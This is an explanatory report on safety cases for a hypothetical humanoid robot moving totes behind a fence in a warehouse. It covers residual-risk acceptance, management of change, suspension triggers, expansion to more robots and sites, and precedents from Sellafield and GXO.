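> The operator accepts the humanoid described in configuration record 1 for moving totes inside the fence, from March 1 to May 31, 2027 or for 1,500 operating hours, whichever ends first. The residual risk is about a 1 in 8,000 chance per year that a gate lock failure or dangerous restart kills someone. This figure excludes battery fires, attacks on the control network and other hazards for which the operator has no reliable estimate. Acceptance requires that no tote weigh more than 18 kg, that a signed check before each shift confirm the floor is dry, that a trained attendant be present on every shift, that the gate switch be inspected weekly, and that the robot not connect to the maker's update service. If any condition fails, the robot stops until the site safety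 manager releases it.

The excluded hazards need to appear next to the figure of 1 in 8,000, because a reader could otherwise mistake it for the total risk. The robot stops on the expiry date unless someone renews the acceptance, so the acceptance cannot continue just because a manager forgot to review it.

An insurer may require more than the law does, such as a field evaluation, near-miss reports or notice before anyone removes the fence. It could also charge more, exclude certain losses or refuse coverage. Most American states require employers to insure against workplace injuries, so losing that coverage could shut down the whole warehouse. But an insurer mainly considers what claims might cost, so its willingness to cover the robot is weak evidence of safety, especially while there are few humanoid accidents on which to base its estimates.

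Workers' powers vary more between countries. In the United States, workers and their representatives can ask OSHA to inspect, and a union can bargain over safety. British employers must consult safety representatives in good time about the effects of new technology, but the representatives have no veto. A German works council has more power because it shares decisions on workplace health rules and on technology that can monitor employees, which could include the robot's cameras. If the council and the employer cannot agree, a conciliation board decides for them.

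At the hypothetical warehouse, the workers' elected representative receives the full record two weeks before the director signs it. The representative can attach an objection, which the director must answer in writing before the robot starts. The representative's signature confirms only that the workers were consulted, so nobody can later use it to claim that the workers accepted the risk.

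## Changes after acceptance and the move to more robots and sites

The operator accepted one configuration of the robot at one site until May 31, 2027, but something will probably change before then. A technician may fit a different gripper, or a manager may cut the night shift. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging robots that run on learned models, lists seven kinds of change that can undermine a safety claim without any obvious failure. They include retraining, new tools, network changes and new users. Management of change is the routine for catching such changes before the robot works in conditions that nobody has assessed.

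### From noticing a change to approving it

Software changes are the easiest to detect. We assume that whenever the hypothetical robot starts, its safety controller compares the checksums and settings with configuration record 1 and keeps the motors off if they differ. No automatic check will detect that someone has moved the conveyor, so the site safety manager also has to countersign every work order within three metres of the fence and every change to the shift plan.

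The manager then finds the claims that depend on the change. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that rechecking only the updated component may be enough if it still meets its interface contract (what the components around it rely on it to do). A change to the boundary between components can invalidate several other claims. Suppose the old tote-handling policy only told the balance controller where to walk and how fast. A new version that uses the same commands and speed limit mainly needs testing on how it handles totes. If the new version moves the legs directly, every result about stopping and falling is also in doubt.

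*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a sensor or software revision can invalidate limits on timing. For example, if a new person detector takes a tenth of a second longer in the unfenced phase, the person walks 16 cm further and the robot moves 10 cm further. The 6.48 m separation then has to increase by 26 cm, even if the new detector is more accurate.

The manager decides what to retest by weighing the effort each test takes against the importance of the claim it supports. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests automatically rerunning checks that take little effort and having people review high-impact claims. At the warehouse, a model checker could recheck the gate logic overnight, while an engineer decides whether the stopping tests still apply.

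*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing each new version with an earlier one and keeping a dated record of the evidence. The warehouse should always use the version the director accepted for this comparison. If each version is instead allowed to fall up to 5% more often than the one before it, the robot could fall 63% more often after ten updates, even though every update passed.

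Finally, someone approves the change or keeps the robot stopped. The safety manager can approve a change that affects no claim about a fatal hazard. The director and the independent assessor must both sign any other change, as they did for the original acceptance.

### Four changes at the warehouse

All the details in this table are assumed.

| Change | Claims in doubt | Retest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
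| New version of the tote-handling policy | Dropped totes, lost contact and the residual risk figure | Gripper, full-load stopping and lost-communications tests | Approve for two weeks while counting jams, with the old version ready |
| Gripper that holds totes 15 cm further out | The same claims, plus falls and crushing | The same tests, plus gate trials, dummy falls against the fence and new layout measurements | Keep the robot stopped until it passes |
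| Conveyor moved 40 cm towards the fence | Crushing, and restarting with someone inside | Measure the room to step clear, and check the view from the reset button while someone kneels | Approve after a morning's checks |
| Night shift cut from two people to one | Falls, restarting and battery fire | Night drill with one person | Approve, but leave a fallen robot where it is until the day shift |

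A new version of the learned policy can increase the risk to workers, even though the fenced case contains no safety claim for the policy. If the new version causes twice as many jams, workers enter the enclosure twice as often, and the yearly risk of a death rises from about 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 4,000, although the lock and keys work as well as before. The operator can detect the change quickly by counting jams. About 20 normally occur in five working days, and the chance of 30 or more is only about 2% if the underlying rate has not changed.

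A maker's success figures may not reveal such a problem in advance. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own work, describes an experiment with two specialised policies that both picked up a cube without fail. Each supplied 200 successful examples for training a separate, more general policy. One of the resulting policies succeeded in all 30 trials and the other in only 16. Only the better policy's examples included recoveries from awkward positions that it would itself get into.

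The new gripper needs more retesting, even though it looks like a smaller change. Holding an 18 kg tote 15 cm further out moves the combined centre of mass of robot and tote about 2 cm forward, which leaves less margin before the robot tips forward. The policy was trained with the old gripper and may need retraining, so the operator could be changing both the gripper and the policy at once. If the robot then drops totes, restoring the old software may not help, because that version was never tested with the new gripper.

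The staffing change is the easiest to miss because one trained attendant still satisfies the acceptance record. Working alone even removes the hazard of one attendant restarting the robot while another is in the enclosure. However, a lone attendant has nobody to help with the hoist or to notice if they are injured in the enclosure. The attendant therefore needs to check in by radio before and after every entry, and the robot has to stop during the attendant's breaks.

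### Events that suspend the acceptance

If a condition of the acceptance fails, for example because the floor is wet, the safety manager can release the robot once the problem is fixed. A suspension is more serious because it follows an event that suggests a claim in the safety case may be false, so only the director and the assessor together can lift it.

The table lists proposed triggers for the warehouse. In every case, the safety manager stops the robot and tells the director, the assessor and the workers' representative.

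| Event | Who investigates | Who else needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Robot or tote strikes, traps or injures anyone | Outside investigator chosen by the director, with the workers' representative | Maker, integrator, insurer and, for serious injuries, OSHA |
| Gate opens while the motors have power, or robot restarts with a key missing | Integrator, with the assessor checking its work | Maker and other sites with the same gate |
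| Robot or tote crosses the fence | Integrator and maker, with the assessor checking their work | Insurer and other sites with the same fence |
| Battery smokes or overheats | Maker and an outside battery specialist | Fire service and insurer |
| Software, safety settings or gate switch differ from the record without approval | Safety manager, with security specialists if a break-in is possible | Maker and integrator |
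| Maker or another customer reports a safety defect in the same configuration | Maker, with the safety manager checking whether it applies here | Integrator and insurer |

A single fall inside the closed fence is not on the list because the case already allows for it. Three falls in a month should suspend the acceptance, since the maker's tests supported an upper limit of about one fall a year.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sets out a response in which staff first make people safe, then preserve the evidence, find the technical and organisational causes, correct them and check the correction before the robot returns to work. At the warehouse, nobody should restart the robot to see if the problem recurs, because this could overwrite the log and would move the robot from where it stopped. The log needs to show the software and hardware versions, the job, the actions the robot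 proposed and carried out, any human intervention and the exact times.

The maker will probably have to help interpret the log, but it shouldn't investigate an injury alone when its product may be at fault. Investigators also need to look beyond the last part that failed. For example, a gate may open early because a wire came loose, and the loose wire may have gone unnoticed because a supervisor skipped three weekly inspections.

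American employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or an in-patient hospitalisation within 24 hours. They don't have to report near misses, so if a robot falls where a worker was standing a second earlier, other customers may never hear about it. The purchase contract should therefore require the maker to tell the buyer about near misses at other sites, without naming the customers if necessary.

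Some warning signs call for a milder response. *Towards Safe World Models* suggests freezing learning, going back to an earlier version, narrowing the operating conditions or asking a person to review the problem. If stumbles doubled at the warehouse, the operator could limit totes to 10 kg while an engineer looked for the cause. A person should decide when to remove the limit, because there is little direct evidence that systems can safely recertify themselves after an update.

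### More hours, more robots, another site or no fence

Longer use, extra robots, new sites and removing the fence affect different parts of the safety case, though companies tend to describe any such expansion as "scaling".

| Expansion | Evidence that carries over | What the operator must redo | New hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hours for the same robot | Gate, stopping and fence tests, while robot and site still match the records | Battery and wear tests for the longer period, and drills with any new shifts | Worn joints, ageing batteries and seasonal conditions |
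| More identical robots at the same site | The maker's tests of the design, and the site's floor and lighting measurements | Commissioning tests for each robot and enclosure, wireless tests with all robots running, and drills with simultaneous jams | One software fault affects every robot, and robots block or hit each other |
| Another site, still with a fence | The maker's tests, and the design of the lock and fence | Site record, layout, commissioning tests, consultation and drills | Untrained people and different local habits |
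| No fence | Battery and gripper tests, if the robot is unchanged | Hazard analysis, and the arguments about falls, detection, stopping and people | Robot can walk up to untrained people and fall on them |

Even the simplest-looking expansion, running the robot for longer, may go beyond what the tests in the case cover. The robot's battery is charged about 4,000 times a year, but the tests behind the acceptance cover only 1,000 charges. An acceptance that runs from March to May also provides no experience of winter.

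Adding robots can make the risk to individual workers too high even if every robot is as safe as the first. An attendant who made every entry for one robot would face a risk of death of about 1 in 8,000 a year. The risk would rise to about 1 in 1,600 with five robots and about 1 in 1,000, Britain's usual limit for workers, with eight. In practice, several attendants would share the entries, which would lower each attendant's risk but not the expected number of deaths.

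Robots that share software can also fail together. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a system that repeatedly updates one policy using experience from sixteen robots. Such a fleet can learn faster than a single robot, but a bad update could reach all sixteen.

The American mobile robot standard treats a fleet as something to assess in its own right, and ANSI lists fleets under Part 2, the part for integrators. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on a pendant that lets a person stop a robot immediately. In a fleet, the person holding the pendant has to know which robot it stops. If it stops all of them, the safety case has to cover several robots falling at once.

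An identical fence may be weaker at a second site. If the concrete floor is thinner, the bolts that anchor the posts may pull out when the robot falls against the fence, so the integrator has to check the anchors before relying on the first site's impact tests.

Removing the fence changes what the robot itself has to do. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels of justified trust, from T0 to T5. Its example of T1 is a guarded industrial sequence in a restricted workspace, and its example of T3 is a warehouse robot that picks and places goods under validated conditions. At T3, the robot must recognise that it can no longer continue safely while there is still time to act. More hours behind the fence, or more fenced robots, would not show that the hypothetical humanoid can do this.

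### Proposed conditions for each step

The conditions below are a proposal for the hypothetical warehouse and do not come from a standard.

| Step | Proposed entry conditions |
|---|---|
| More hours | Wear tests cover the whole new period. Jams and early attempts to open the gate are no more frequent than the risk calculation assumed. The director and assessor renew the acceptance. |
| More robots | The first robot has completed 1,500 hours with no unresolved suspension. Every update runs on one robot for ten working days before the others receive it. No attendant's total risk exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. |
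| Another site | The new site passes its own commissioning tests. Its workers have reviewed the hazard log. Both sites receive each other's incident reports. |
| No fence | The same robot model has worked behind a fence through a full year. Certified sensors detect standing, kneeling and lying people. The maker has shown how often the robot falls when it stops, and observations show that people keep to the walkways. An assessor has accepted a new safety case. |

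With only two robots, one attendant could not make every entry, because the combined risk of about 1 in 4,000 would exceed the limit of 1 in 5,000. The operator could share the entries among more people, but fitting the better gate lock or reducing jams would protect everyone.

Before removing the fence, the operator could test the robot's person detection while people are still protected. The robot would respond to passers-by as if there were no fence, and fixed cameras would show whom it missed. The robot's sensors would have to be able to see through the fence. If 20 people an hour passed, the robot would encounter 30,000 in 1,500 hours. Even if it missed none of them, its true miss rate could still be one person in 10,000, or one every 25 working days. The trial could therefore reveal poor detection, but it could not justify relying on the robot's person detection alone.

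The operator should also avoid introducing a new robot model and removing the fence at the same time. If the robot then stopped or stumbled more often, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was the new model or the people nearby.

### How Sellafield and GXO expanded

Sellafield, the British nuclear site, has expanded its use of the four-legged robot Spot gradually. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* describes a three-day trial in 2021, followed in 2022/23 by a search for suitable jobs and demonstrations in active areas. Spot first worked in a highly radioactive (C5) area in 2023/24. IET's *Robot dogs could help decommission Sellafield nuclear plant after successful trials* reports that in 2025 operators controlled it from outside the licensed site for the first time, from a science park about eight miles away. Sellafield Ltd now plans to make Spot part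 of routine work and to explore its use at other nuclear sites.

WiredGov's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* (2025) reports that the team also tested a new tool separately, successfully and without radioactive material, at the JET fusion facility in Culham before the trial at Sellafield. This matches the proposal to treat a new gripper as a separate change.

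Spot's expansion is a poor precedent for removing a fence, because the robot's main purpose is to keep people out of dangerous places. One operator said in IoT Insider's *Using Spot for a spotless nuclear clean up* that a human entry used to take two operators, up to seven other people and up to four hours of preparation for an hour's work. Each additional job for Spot can therefore reduce people's exposure to radiation, whereas removing the warehouse fence would increase their exposure to the robot.

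GXO began piloting the humanoid Digit in late 2023 and followed with a multi-year agreement in June 2024 (Agility Robotics, 2024). It then kept to one Georgia site for more than two years. The next two sites will also start with Digit 4, and Agility Robotics (2026) announced that they should switch to Digit 5 once it is commercially available. Starting the new sites with a familiar model is sensible because the site and the robot then don't change at the same time.

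The public announcement does not explain what safety results allowed GXO to expand. It describes Agility's strategy as establishing value at one site before extending to others, but gives no safety conditions for the change to Digit 5. KultureGeek's *Digit : le robot humanoïde va travailler dans deux nouveaux entrepôts GXO* notes that it also omits the number of robots, the length of the first phase and whether the job will be the same as in Georgia. The companies may have agreed on safety conditions privately, but another warehouse cannot copy conditions that are not public. GXO's experience so far also includes no example of removing the fence.

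### A full case for every site, or a shared one

One objection to site-by-site safety cases is the amount of work. GXO has more than 1,000 facilities. Assuming each full case takes an assessor two months, 1,000 cases would take one person about 170 years. Under that pressure, assessors might copy the previous site's case instead of assessing the new site. Delay also puts workers at risk, because they continue to lift heavy totes by hand.

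Supporters reply that accidents begin with the differences between sites. No test by the maker would include the wet floor by the dock door, the hidden space behind the conveyor or the broom handle over the fence. The older finding that most robot injuries happened outside normal operation supports this view, since jam clearing and repairs depend heavily on the layout and the staff. But makers know of no serious injuries from humanoids, so nobody can yet tell how often local differences cause them. A faulty update sent to every site might be more dangerous than any local difference, and the fault could go unnoticed in all 1,000 separate safety cases.

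The most practical approach is a reusable product case with a supplement for each site. European railway signalling already does something similar, with separate safety cases for a generic product, a generic application and a specific installation. For humanoids, the American mobile robot standards provide much of the structure, because they separate the maker's duties from those at the site. According to ANSI, they also require the maker to give the integrator information for use, which could include the product case.

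International standards provide less help with the operator's duties. Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* reports that A3 developed a separate part of the American standard for users of industrial robots because ISO standards do not address user requirements.

For the hypothetical robot, the product case would contain the evidence on grippers, batteries, lost communications and falls. The site supplement would cover the floor, layout, fence anchors, staffing and drills. Every condition in the product case needs a matching entry in the supplement. For example, if the product case requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.5, the supplement should give the measured value, the date and who measured it. If each supplement took an assessor two weeks, 1,000 sites would take just under 40 years of assessor time instead of 170.

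The division works well for fenced robots because the fence makes many differences between sites unimportant. It works less well without a fence, especially if the robot relies on sensors in the building. FORT Robotics (2026) is promoting a system in which external sensors control the robot's behaviour. The maker can test the sensors and software in advance, but only the site can show that nobody has turned a camera or blocked it with pallets. For the first unfenced sites, the supplement may need to be longer than the product case.

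Each supplement should also name the version of the product case it relies on. If the maker finds that its stopping tests used the wrong gripper, it can then tell every affected site to stop its robots the same day.
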